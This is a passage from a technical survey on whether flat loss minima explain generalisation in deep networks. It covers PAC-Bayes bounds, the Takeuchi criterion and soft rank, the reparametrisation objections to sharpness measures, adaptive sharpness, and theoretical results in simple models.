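Dziugaite and Roy searched directly for a wide region of low error around the trained weights, without computing a Hessian. They gave each weight its own noise variance and adjusted the weights and variances together by gradient descent for 200,000 steps to make the bound small. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, so the divergence penalises the weights only for their distance from that starting point. The prior's variance must also be chosen independently of the data, but the best value depends on the data. They therefore applied the theorem to a grid of possible variances and divided the permitted failure probability among them, which adds roughly ten nats to a divergence of several thousand.

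Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The noisy networks misclassified 3.2% to 3.5% of test images, and the original networks 1.3% to 1.8%. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the theorem that is tighter at low error rates. For the network with one layer of 600 units, it gave 16.1%, whereas the square-root formula above would give about 24%. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the divergence rose from 5,144 nats to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. That network's test error was 51%, so any valid bound for it had to be far above those for true labels.

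These limits apply to the noisy networks. The theorem doesn't rule out that a trained network does worse than its own noisy copies, and Dziugaite and Roy name controlling the error of the network at the centre of Q as a goal for later work. Flatness is also not the only reason for the result. In the slides of a talk, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) attribute it to the "size/flatness/location" of the minima, and location is again the distance r.

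### Bounds from a fast-decaying spectrum

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, related such bounds to the Hessian's spectrum. They found that after a sharp initial drop, the eigenvalues were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over an enormous range. They call this spectrum "sloppy" because the weights can move a long way along most eigenvectors without affecting the loss. If the noise can differ between eigenvectors, it can be almost as wide as the prior along these flat directions, so only the few steep ones add much to the divergence. (The formula for this kind of noise is closely related to the Laplace evidence, which a later section covers.) *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) had already aligned the noise with approximate eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian to tighten Dziugaite and Roy's bound.

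In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues count an eigenvalue as steep if its size is at least ε/(2(m − 1)), where ε acts as a prior precision. This count is similar to the effective number of parameters but uses a hard cutoff. A fully connected network with about 800,000 weights had about 2,500 steep directions, or 0.3% of the total. For an MNIST network with 600 hidden units, the bound was 0.32. This is looser than Dziugaite and Roy's bounds, but it comes from a formula, without optimising a separate variance for every weight.

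Yang and colleagues trace the sloppiness to the data. The correlation matrix of typical inputs also has a sloppy spectrum, and networks trained on atypical inputs that lacked such a spectrum generalised poorly. This plausibly explains part of why deep networks do well on natural images. It is less useful for choosing between two networks trained on the same images, because the inputs tend to give both a sloppy spectrum.

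### Bounds in 2026

Researchers are still working on the step from the noisy network to the one that people use. It would be easy if the loss were convex in the weights, since the loss at the average weights would then be no greater than the average loss, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. Earlier methods relied on the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next best, or gave a guarantee for a single network drawn at random from Q. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, instead write down the exact cost of the step. It is the amount by which noise raises the training loss, minus the amount by which it raises the test loss. In the quadratic approximation the cost is

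(σ²/2) · [tr(H_train) − tr(H_test)]

where H_test is the Hessian of the test loss at the same weights. The noise cancels out if the two surfaces are equally curved.

Nobody can compute the test curvature from training data, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the difference between test and training curvature for all weights within a given radius. The bound requires smooth activation functions and contains first and second derivatives of the network's outputs. Every extra term shrinks to zero as the training set grows. They compare the bound's value with earlier bounds for linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, and they test a training penalty inspired by the bound on CIFAR-10.

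In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) apply the isotropic argument derived above to transformers. The transformers learn a weighted sum of parities of a bit string, where each parity records whether a certain subset of the bits contains an even number of ones. Lintilhac and Shaikh build a small transformer by hand that computes this function exactly, and calculate its weight norm and Hessian trace. They assume that the trained transformer's weight norm and average curvature are no greater than the hand-built one's. In their experiments, both were lower in the trained transformers by a factor of about 100.

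The quadratic approximation was the weak point. Lintilhac and Shaikh write the rise in training loss as (σ²/2) tr(H) plus a remainder, which depends on how much the Hessian changes between the original and the perturbed weights. For a sum of ten parities of two bits each, on strings of 20 bits, the bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 training examples if they measure the remainder on the hand-built transformer. If they bound the remainder mathematically, the bound needs about two billion examples, some 2,000 times the number of possible inputs (about a million).

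The description-length idea can also give a non-vacuous bound without the Hessian. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, cite Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who compressed a network's weights and used the length of the compressed description in the bound's complexity term.

### The Takeuchi criterion

An information criterion estimates the gap itself instead of limiting it. The one that suits a network whose model of the data may be wrong goes back to Takeuchi in 1976:

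expected gap ≈ tr(C H⁻¹) / m

C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, so it measures how much the direction in which the weights should move varies from one example to another.

The formula can be derived from how far sampling noise displaces the minimum. Let w* be the weights with the lowest population loss. At w*, the gradients of single examples average to zero over the population, but their average over m training examples differs from zero by a random amount with covariance C/m. Training moves the weights to where the training gradient is zero. Suppose for simplicity that C and H have the same eigenvectors, and let ν be the gradient variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The displacement in that direction then has variance ν/(mλ²). On average, it raises the population loss by half of λ times this variance, or ν/(2mλ), and lowers the training loss by the same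 amount, so the direction adds ν/(mλ) to the gap.

For a given amount of gradient noise, a flatter direction adds more to the gap because its larger displacement outweighs its lower curvature. If the model can represent the true distribution and the loss is minus the log probability, C equals H. Each direction then adds 1/m whatever its curvature, so the gap is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, as in Akaike's older criterion. This would give an implausibly large gap of 560 nats for a network with 28 million weights and 50,000 training images.

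Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that any estimate based on curvature alone must fail in some cases, because curvature measures the response to a change in the data, not the size of that change. Their simplest example is estimating the mean of some numbers by least squares. With the loss ½(x − θ)², the second derivative is 1 for every dataset, but the expected generalisation gap is the variance of the numbers divided by the sample size m, so two datasets with identical Hessians can have gaps that differ a thousandfold.

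### Testing the criterion on networks

The many near-zero eigenvalues of a deep network make H⁻¹ enormous or undefined, so Thomas and colleagues discarded all eigenvalues below a fixed fraction of the largest. To compute the matrices exactly, they shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels. They trained five small architectures with various learning rates, batch sizes and training set sizes. The criterion followed the generalisation gap closely, and much better than the trace of the Hessian did.

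However, they computed both matrices on test data. The gradient on an example grows with the network's error on that example, so C on the test set contains much information about test error. The experiment supports the formula but does not show that it can predict the gap from the training set.

Naganuma and colleagues tested Takeuchi's criterion on more than 5,000 models of up to 134 million weights, using approximate matrices for the larger ones to reduce computation. Their theory covers the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its outputs change almost linearly with its weights during training. Takeuchi's derivation requires a unique minimum, which exists in this regime but not in ordinary networks, if only because swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. The criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap in networks they consider close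 to this regime, but the correlation disappeared outside it. In one small three-layer network, the correlation was negative even with exact matrices. In their larger experiments, neither the trace of H nor the trace of C correlated with the gap on its own.

Naganuma and colleagues judged closeness to the linear regime mainly by the ratio of weights to training examples, which they acknowledge is not sufficient, and they used neither batch normalisation nor data augmentation. They also estimated the criterion on validation data. Anyone with validation data can measure the loss on it directly, so the criterion is useful only if it has some advantage over that loss. They argue that it is less noisy. In a single search over training settings, selecting by the criterion kept the best run, while selecting by validation loss kept only the third best. They also cite Nakai and colleagues' benchmark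 of 10,000 training configurations, in which information criteria often had negligible predictive power unless the test data came from a different distribution.

### Flatness as a soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, turn the criterion into one that needs only curvature. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, adds a constant α to every eigenvalue, so the gap becomes tr(C(H + αI)⁻¹)/m, where I is the identity matrix, with an error that vanishes along with α. If C equals H, this is

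expected gap ≈ (1/m) Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

The sum is the effective number of parameters, which Shoham and colleagues call the soft rank of the Hessian. It increases with every eigenvalue, so it is a measure of sharpness. It also resolves the contradiction with the previous formula, because directions whose eigenvalues are far below α no longer add to the gap. Weight decay holds the weights in place along those directions. Networks A and B from the first section have 20 and 500 effective parameters. With 10,000 training examples, their predicted gaps are 0.002 and 0.05, although their traces are almost equal and A has by far the larger λmax.

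C equals H only under two assumptions. The first is that the network is calibrated, meaning that among all examples that receive the same output, each label occurs as often as the network predicts. The second is that the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs with respect to the weights. Both assumptions apply to the population, at the weights that minimise the population loss.

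When a network is overconfident, as modern networks often are, the formula needs an extra factor, roughly the network's mean squared error divided by its mean uncertainty. Suppose a classifier always gives 99% probability to one class and 1% to another. If it is right on every training example, the factor is 0.01 on the training set. If it is wrong on 5% of new examples, the factor on those examples as a whole is about 5, or 500 times as large. Shoham and colleagues conclude that one can estimate the soft rank from training data but not this factor, so training data isn't enough to estimate the gap fully when a network overfits.

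They tested the measures on three small architectures, again with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the training set size, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They computed everything from training data, using the Fisher information matrix, which is usually close to the Hessian at a minimum. These are the rank correlations with the gap:

| Measure | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
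| Log-determinant term | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, diagonal entries only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| λmax | 0.08 |

This is the best result so far for any curvature measure, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two leading measures take the weight decay α as an input, while the trace and λmax do not. Weight decay varied between the networks and may well have affected their gaps directly, so α alone might also have scored well. The correlations also pool networks trained on different datasets and different numbers of examples. Computing τ among networks that share a dataset, training set size and weight decay would show how much the eigenvalues themselves contribute. Shoham and colleagues also looked at subsets of the networks ordered by overfitting and found that the correlation weakened as overfitting grew, especially for the soft rank, as expected given the missing factor.

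### An upper limit is not a ranking

The soft rank is an estimate of the generalisation gap, so it can be right or wrong about which of two networks has the larger gap. An upper bound does not predict this order, because the error can lie anywhere below the bound. If greater flatness gives one network a bound of 0.2 and a sharper network has a bound of 0.3, their true errors could still be 0.05 and 0.02. To infer that flatter networks generalise better, one would also need a lower bound that falls with flatness, or evidence that the distance between the upper bound and the error is about the same for every network.

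Dziugaite and Roy's six networks trained on true labels, for example, form 15 pairs, two of which have equal test errors. In ten of the other 13, the trained network with the higher bound had the lower test error. For the noisy networks, to which the bounds apply, the order was wrong in seven of the 13 pairs with different errors, about as many as expected by chance. The test errors differ by at most half a percentage point, so these results are not evidence that networks with looser bounds generalise better. The bounds differ by up to six points and mostly rise with the number of weights.

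There may be no bound tight enough to rank all networks. According to Naganuma and colleagues, Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that no bound computed from the training data alone can be tight for all learning algorithms and data distributions when networks have many more weights than examples. The terms of a bound may still be useful as predictors, but this has to be tested by experiment. Jiang and colleagues tried two measures modelled on PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine the weight norm with average-case and worst-case sharpness. Cheng and colleagues report granulated coefficients of 0.360 and 0.398 for these measures, and note that removing the norm made little difference, although the derivation requires it.

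## Theory: the same function can have almost any curvature

In the bounds and criteria above, curvature always appears with another quantity, such as the distance from the prior, the gradient noise or the weight decay. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) explains why curvature alone can't be enough. In many common networks, one can change the weights to make λmax arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes, so its test error stays the same.

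### Two weights and one data point

The smallest example is a network with two weights and the output w₂w₁x. Fit it to a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1 under squared error:

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1. At any such point, the second derivatives are w₂² for the first weight, w₁² for the second, and 1 for the mixed term. The determinant of the Hessian is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the trace:

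λmax = w₁² + w₂²

| Weights | Function | λmax |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 |

Both networks return their input unchanged, so no test set can tell them apart.

The Bayesian summaries also depend on which of the two solutions we pick. With a prior precision of 0.1, the log-determinant term rises from 1.5 to 3.5 nats, and the effective number of parameters from 0.95 to 0.999. Multiplying the trace by the squared distance from the prior's centre, as the PAC-Bayes bound does, makes the difference larger. If the prior is centred on the origin, the squared distance equals the trace, w₁² + w₂², so the product rises from 4 to about 10,000. The bound is still valid for the second network, but it is much looser.

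Measuring the size of the low-loss region instead of its curvature doesn't help either. The solutions lie along the infinitely long curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the strip of low loss around it has infinite area even though it keeps narrowing. Dinh and colleagues prove that all minima are likewise infinitely flat by this measure in networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative inputs with zero.

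### ReLU layers and normalisation

For any positive number a, a ReLU satisfies relu(az) = a · relu(z). Multiplying the weights of one layer by a and dividing those of the next by a therefore leaves the function unchanged. By the chain rule, the Hessian at the new weights is

H_new = D H D

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/a for each weight in the first layer and a for each weight in the second. With a = 0.1, the block of the Hessian for the first layer grows a hundredfold. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, point out that one can also rescale each hidden unit separately, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 scales that can be set freely.

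Tolerating a few large eigenvalues and requiring only that most be small does not avoid the problem, because many eigenvalues can grow at once in a deep ReLU network. Dinh and colleagues show this by shrinking every layer except the one with the fewest weights and enlarging that one to keep the function unchanged. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can exceed any chosen value.

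Normalisation layers allow even more freedom. Batch normalisation divides a unit's input by its spread over the batch, so multiplying all the weights that feed the unit by a has no effect on the output. Differentiating L(aw) = L(w) twice gives

H(aw) = H(w)/a²

Doubling these weights divides the curvature with respect to them by four. In the two-weight network, λmax can't fall below 2, because w₁² + w₂² is at least 2w₁w₂. Normalisation removes this lower limit, so rescaling these weights can make the same function arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to them.

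The same problem arises under any smooth change of coordinates. Curvature measures how much the loss rises per unit of squared distance, so its value depends on the rule for measuring distance between weight settings (the metric). According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that the dependence on coordinates disappears if one states the metric explicitly and transforms it along with the weights. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point, takes the trace of the Hessian on the resulting smaller space, and uses it to derive generalisation bounds. The bounds apply to networks that fit their training data exactly under squared error, with further assumptions about how well the training examples cover the data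 distribution. But the trace still depends on the metric chosen for the smaller space, so removing the symmetry is not enough to determine how flat a network is.

### Confident predictions flatten the loss

Cross-entropy creates a separate scaling problem, in which the function does change. For example, if a classifier has one weight w and assigns probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) to the correct class of its only training example, the second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p).

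| w | Probability of correct class | Training loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The predicted class is the same in every row, but the curvature falls by a factor of more than 2,000. The same thing happens in a multi-class network when the logits (the outputs before they become probabilities) grow after the network has fitted its data. If nothing penalises large weights, the loss has no minimum at any finite w, so the measured curvature depends on when training stops.

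Growing logits leave the test error unchanged but can raise the test cross-entropy, as in Smith and Le's overconfident logistic regression. Low curvature can therefore accompany a worse test loss.

*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) extends the argument to deep networks. As the weights grow, the derivatives of the outputs grow at most polynomially, while the cross-entropy factor shrinks exponentially. Weight decay keeps the weights small and usually improves generalisation, so it should also make solutions sharper. Granziol first tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, where the loss is convex and so has no competing minima. Going from no weight decay to the strongest setting raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08%, or about 30 of the 5,000 validation images, and λmax from 12.26 to 15.84. In a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights, trained on the 100-class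 image dataset CIFAR-100, weight decay raised accuracy by more than five percentage points and λmax almost thirtyfold.

The result for the large network probably has more than one cause. The network uses batch normalisation, so shrinking its weights raises the curvature even if the function stays the same. Making the weights about 5.5 times smaller would be enough to raise the curvature thirtyfold. The logistic regression has no normalisation layers, so it is cleaner evidence for Granziol's argument, though its effect is much smaller.

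### Does training reach such points?

A common reply to Dinh and colleagues is that nobody trains a network to weights like (10, 0.1). Kaur and colleagues call the construction artificial and think stochastic gradient descent would be unlikely to reach such weights. Some theory supports this. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, preserves the difference between the squared lengths of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors in linear and ReLU networks.

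In the two-weight network, the preserved difference is Δ = w₁² − w₂², and training ends at

λmax = √(4 + Δ²)

If the weights start at (0.1, 0.2), Δ is −0.03 and training ends near (0.99, 1.01), with λmax barely above 2. To end at (10, 0.1), they would have to start with a Δ of 99.99. Common initialisation schemes give adjacent layers similar norms, so the differences start small and stay small.

Larger steps tend to balance the weights further. At a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at a minimum with λmax above 20, which rules out (10, 0.1). Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, study the same loss for a product of any number of weights. They prove that, for a large set of starting points and step sizes, gradient descent never raises the λmax of the minimum that gradient flow would reach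 from the current weights. They also observed this λmax declining steadily in practical image classifiers.

The reply is weaker for networks with normalisation layers. Lengthening the weights before such a layer doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to them and every finite gradient step makes them longer. Their final length depends on the step size, the number of steps and the weight decay, all of which vary between ordinary training runs. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained residual networks with normalisation on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. The gap between training and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the trace and 0.91 with a measure corrected for scale. They seem to have changed the loss as well as the scaling, so it is unclear which change helped.

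Granziol instead replies that rescaling changes the gradient as drastically as the Hessian, yet gradient descent finds good solutions. This shows that a quantity can be useful without being invariant, but it is not evidence that λmax helps predict generalisation.

Kaur and colleagues accept that the contrived points show a high λmax does not by itself cause bad generalisation, even if training never reaches those points. They note that the construction leaves open whether λmax could still be a useful predictor in realistic networks, though their own experiments, covered later, cast doubt on that too. The two-weight network shows how λmax could predict generalisation without causing it. If the target is t instead of 1, the balanced solution has λmax = 2|t|, so among balanced networks λmax measures how steep the learned function is. It then predicts generalisation only to the extent that steepness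 does, and only while training keeps the weights balanced. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function. In its synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly.

### Adaptive sharpness

Another response is to change the measure. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness, which limits the size of each perturbation relative to the weight it changes:

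maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with √(Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ ρ

Suppose that multiplying each weight wᵢ by some aᵢ never changes the loss. A perturbation δᵢ of the old weights then corresponds to a perturbation aᵢδᵢ of the new ones, which gives the same loss:

L(aw + aδ) = L(w + δ)

The rescaled perturbation also has the same relative size as the original, since aᵢδᵢ/(aᵢwᵢ) = δᵢ/wᵢ. The maximum is therefore taken over the same set of losses before and after rescaling, so adaptive sharpness does not change.

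For small ρ, adaptive sharpness has a simple form in terms of the Hessian. Writing δᵢ = |wᵢ|uᵢ turns the quadratic approximation into ½ uᵀH̃u, where

H̃ᵢⱼ = |wᵢ| |wⱼ| Hᵢⱼ

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the worst-case rise in loss at a minimum is approximately (ρ²/2) λmax(H̃). The average rise under Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ| on each weight is approximately (ρ²/2) tr(H̃). In the two-weight network, every entry of H̃ is 1 at every solution, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

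The worst-case formula fails if the gradient is not zero, because a term proportional to ρ then outweighs the one proportional to ρ². The average-case formula has no such term, since positive and negative perturbations cancel. The difference matters for language models, which are often not at a minimum of the measured loss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues confirm that adaptive sharpness is invariant to the main rescalings in residual networks and, to a close approximation, in vision transformers. Attention layers also have a larger symmetry, which mixes weights through an invertible matrix (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). Only some of the redesigned measures in a later section are invariant to it.

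Kwon and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound from adaptive sharpness. Unlike adaptive sharpness, the bound is not invariant, because it has a second term that grows with the squared length of the weight vector. That squared length is 50 times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

In their own test, they varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Kendall's τ with the generalisation gap was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, τ was −0.30 for ordinary sharpness and 0.53 for adaptive sharpness. The negative value fits Granziol's finding that weight decay makes networks sharper but also makes them generalise better. Larger tests, covered later, were much less favourable to adaptive sharpness.

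### Logit normalisation

Adaptive sharpness does not solve the problem of growing logits. For the one-weight classifier, the adaptive curvature is w²p(1 − p), which still falls from 0.42 at w = 2 to 0.0045 at w = 10. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore divide the logits for each example by their standard deviation across the K classes before computing the cross-entropy:

z̃_c = z_c / √((1/K) Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̄)²)

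where z̄ is the mean logit. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the denominator too, so the normalised logits stay the same. Two networks that differ only in this factor make the same class predictions and now also have the same measured sharpness. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their choice of loss as heuristic, since other losses would also have this property.

After the correction, the measured loss is no longer the one that training minimised. The trained weights need not be a minimum of the normalised loss, so its gradient may dominate worst-case sharpness even at small ρ. The method also requires at least three classes. With only two, the standard deviation of the logits is half the distance between them, so the normalised logits always differ by 2. The loss on an example then depends only on which class the network predicts, and its curvature is zero everywhere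 except at the decision boundary, where it is undefined.

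## Theory: simple models in which flatness can be checked against the truth

Rescaling can make a network that generalises well sharp, but it may not be able to make one that generalises poorly as flat as the best networks. A weaker conjecture could therefore still be true, namely that the flattest of all the weights that fit the training data generalise. Researchers have checked this in models so simple that they know the true function and can work out which solutions are flattest. They have proved the conjecture for some of these models and disproved it for others.

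### Sparse and dense truths need different measures

A diagonal linear network predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, Σ βᵢxᵢ, and stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. It amounts to many copies of the two-weight network from the previous section. With whitened inputs, each copy contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, uᵢ² + vᵢ², to the Hessian at a solution.

These eigenvalues change when uᵢ grows and vᵢ shrinks to compensate. Andriushchenko and colleagues remove this dependence by scaling the perturbations of the two weights according to the ratio of their sizes. The average rise in loss is then proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. The worst-case rise is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|, their ℓ∞ norm. Under the scaling that Kwon and colleagues chose for adaptive sharpness, the average rise is proportional to Σβᵢ² instead. The three measures can disagree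 completely about two solutions:

| Measure | One coefficient of 1 | 100 coefficients of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case, Σ\|βᵢ\| | 1 | 10 |
| Worst-case, largest \|βᵢ\| | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average-case with Kwon's scaling, Σβᵢ² | 1 | 1 |

If only a few inputs actually matter, a small ℓ1 norm is a good sign of generalisation, because it favours solutions with few large coefficients. If all the inputs matter about equally, a small ℓ∞ norm is the better sign. We can't tell from the Hessian alone which case we are in.

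Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant, varying the learning rate and the initial weights. The rescaled trace, which corresponds to the ℓ1 norm, predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace. The rescaled trace still had a τ of only about 0.8, meaning that it ranked about 90% of pairs correctly. The rescaled λmax could rank the networks in the opposite order to the rescaled trace.

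The formulas are only approximate here because inputs can't be whitened when they outnumber the training examples. The trace formula is the safer of the two because it only requires all inputs to have the same scale. In the experiment, half the rescaled trace was close to the ℓ1 norm.

### Flat factorisations have low rank

Replacing the products uᵢvᵢ with a matrix product UVᵀ gives a model of matrix recovery, the task of finding an unknown low-rank matrix M from m measurements, each a weighted sum of M's entries. If U and V have more columns than the rank of M, infinitely many products can match every measurement and still differ from M. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, proved that the flattest solutions that match the measurements recover M in several versions of this problem.

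They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, adjusted for any difference in size between U and V. If the measurements reveal the whole matrix, this trace is proportional to the sum of the squares of the weights in U and V. For a given product of U and V, the smallest possible sum is twice the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. So flatness again favours a small ℓ1 norm, this time of the singular values, and hence a low rank. With partial measurements, the flattest solutions minimise a reweighted nuclear norm whose weights depend on the measurements.

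Ding and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of rd random Gaussian measurements is enough to recover a d × d matrix of rank r exactly, however many columns U and V have. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 has a million entries, but a constant multiple of 5,000 measurements is enough. They also prove exact recovery for a low-rank matrix with a few corrupted entries, and for networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. When each measurement reveals a single entry, they prove only approximate recovery, though their simulations suggest that recovery is exact.

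These theorems strongly support the conjecture, but they don't separate the effect of flatness from that of small weights. When the measurements cover the whole matrix, the flattest factorisations are exactly those with the smallest weights. With Gaussian measurements, the flattest factorisations have nearly the smallest weights, and minimising the weights recovers M from about as many measurements as minimising sharpness does.

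### Networks that depend on a few directions

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) extends the argument to nonlinear networks. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a multi-index model, which means they depend on the input only through its components along a few fixed directions. A two-layer network with no biases and more hidden units than training examples fits the labels exactly.

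They first remove the freedom to rescale. Write a ReLU network as Σ aⱼ relu(θⱼᵀx), where each θⱼ has length 1. Now multiply the weights into unit j by c and divide its output weight by c. The unit is active on half the inputs, so its share of the trace is about

½(d aⱼ²/c² + c²)

where d is the number of inputs. The minimum over c is √d |aⱼ|, so the flattest version of the network has a trace of about √d Σ|aⱼ|. An ℓ1 norm appears once more.

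A wide network whose hidden units point in directions almost unrelated to the true ones can still fit the training labels, but it will do badly on new data. Vardhan and colleagues show that even the flattest rescaling of such a ReLU network has a Hessian trace about √m times the minimum, where m is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of 100, up to constants and logarithms. Dinh and colleagues' construction therefore can't make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest solutions.

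Vardhan and colleagues also prove that every solution within a constant factor of the smallest possible trace generalises, with a test loss that shrinks as the training set grows. The proof requires almost noiseless labels. With m training examples, the standard deviation of the noise must be below about 1/m, or one ten-thousandth for 10,000 examples. With more noise, every exact fit becomes about as sharp as one that generalises poorly.

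The simulations used 100 input dimensions, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. The hidden directions were fixed at random, with a chosen alignment to the target, and the output weights were solved for the flattest solution. These solutions generalised when the target was a sum of five ReLU units, but not when it was a single ReLU unit, because badly aligned hidden units could then fit the data with small output weights. They also failed to generalise when the target depended on half of the input dimensions, a case the theory does not cover.

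### When memorising is as flat as learning

A small change of architecture can reverse the result. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, use inputs made of d values, each +1 or −1, and label each input with the product of its first two values. They compare four two-layer ReLU networks, measuring sharpness by the trace. They also train each one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at a nearby worse point instead of at the current weights. (A later section covers its effects on practical tasks.)

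| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, given a special training set | yes |
| Biases in the hidden layer | no | no |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

Without biases, a ReLU unit is active on about half of all inputs, so it can't respond to one training example alone. The flattest solutions then have a test loss of at most about d/m. With biases, a unit can respond to a single example, because the inputs are corners of a cube and a plane can separate one corner from the rest. A network can therefore memorise the training set by using one unit per example, with zero output on all other inputs.

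To see why this network is as flat as any other, consider a single training example. Let a be the vector of output weights of the active units, h the vector of their activations, and x′ the input with a 1 appended for the bias. When the network fits the data exactly, the trace is twice the average of the following quantity over the examples:

‖a‖²‖x′‖² + ‖h‖² ≥ 2‖x′‖ |aᵀh| = 2√(d + 1)

The last step holds because aᵀh is the label, ±1, and x′ has length √(d + 1). The trace is therefore at least 4√(d + 1), or 22.3 for the 30 inputs in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The memorising network reaches this minimum, and so does a network with four hidden units that classifies all 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible inputs correctly. The trace therefore can't distinguish the two, even when the first has memorised only 100 training examples.

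Other summaries of the spectrum distinguish the two networks. In the memorising network, no two examples share a unit, so their gradients are perpendicular and the Hessian has 100 equal eigenvalues of 0.22. In the four-unit network, about 25 examples share each unit, and their overlapping gradients produce four eigenvalues of about 3 and many smaller ones. Networks A and B in the first section differed in the same way. The memorising network is more than ten times flatter by λmax, but the log-determinant and the effective number of parameters both rank it as more complex, as they did network B.

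In the experiments, SAM found a flatter solution for the network with biases than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. With simplified layer normalisation, memorising solutions are again among the flattest, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than the trace must explain this, and Wen and colleagues don't know what.

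Vardhan and colleagues reply that the memorising network requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex region containing all the inputs, and that this is unlikely when there are as many Gaussian inputs as dimensions. This looks mistaken, because d random points in d dimensions are all corners of that region, just as three random points in three-dimensional space are the corners of a triangle. The absence of biases better explains why the two results differ. Vardhan and colleagues also say that their theorems extend to networks with biases, which is hard to reconcile with the memorising network.

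### The step size limits roughness

Another line of work starts from λmax. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only at minima where λmax is at most 2/η, known as stable minima. In 2021, Mulayoff and colleagues showed how this restricts the function that a two-layer ReLU network with one input can learn if it fits its data exactly. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extended the result to imperfect fits under squared error:

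∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ λmax/2 − ½ + x_max √(2L)

The inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, where x_max is at least 1. The learned function f is piecewise linear, so the integral adds up its changes in slope, each weighted by g. At a stable minimum, λmax/2 is at most 1/η, so a larger step size forces f to be smoother.

The weight g(x) depends on the data on either side of x. If a share p of the examples lies to the right of x, with mean μ, the right side gives p²(μ − x)√(1 + μ²). The left side gives the mirror image, and g is the smaller of the two. For inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, g is 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at 0.9. A bend at 0.9 gets about 1/800 of the weight of the same bend at the centre, because the hidden unit that makes it is active on very few examples.

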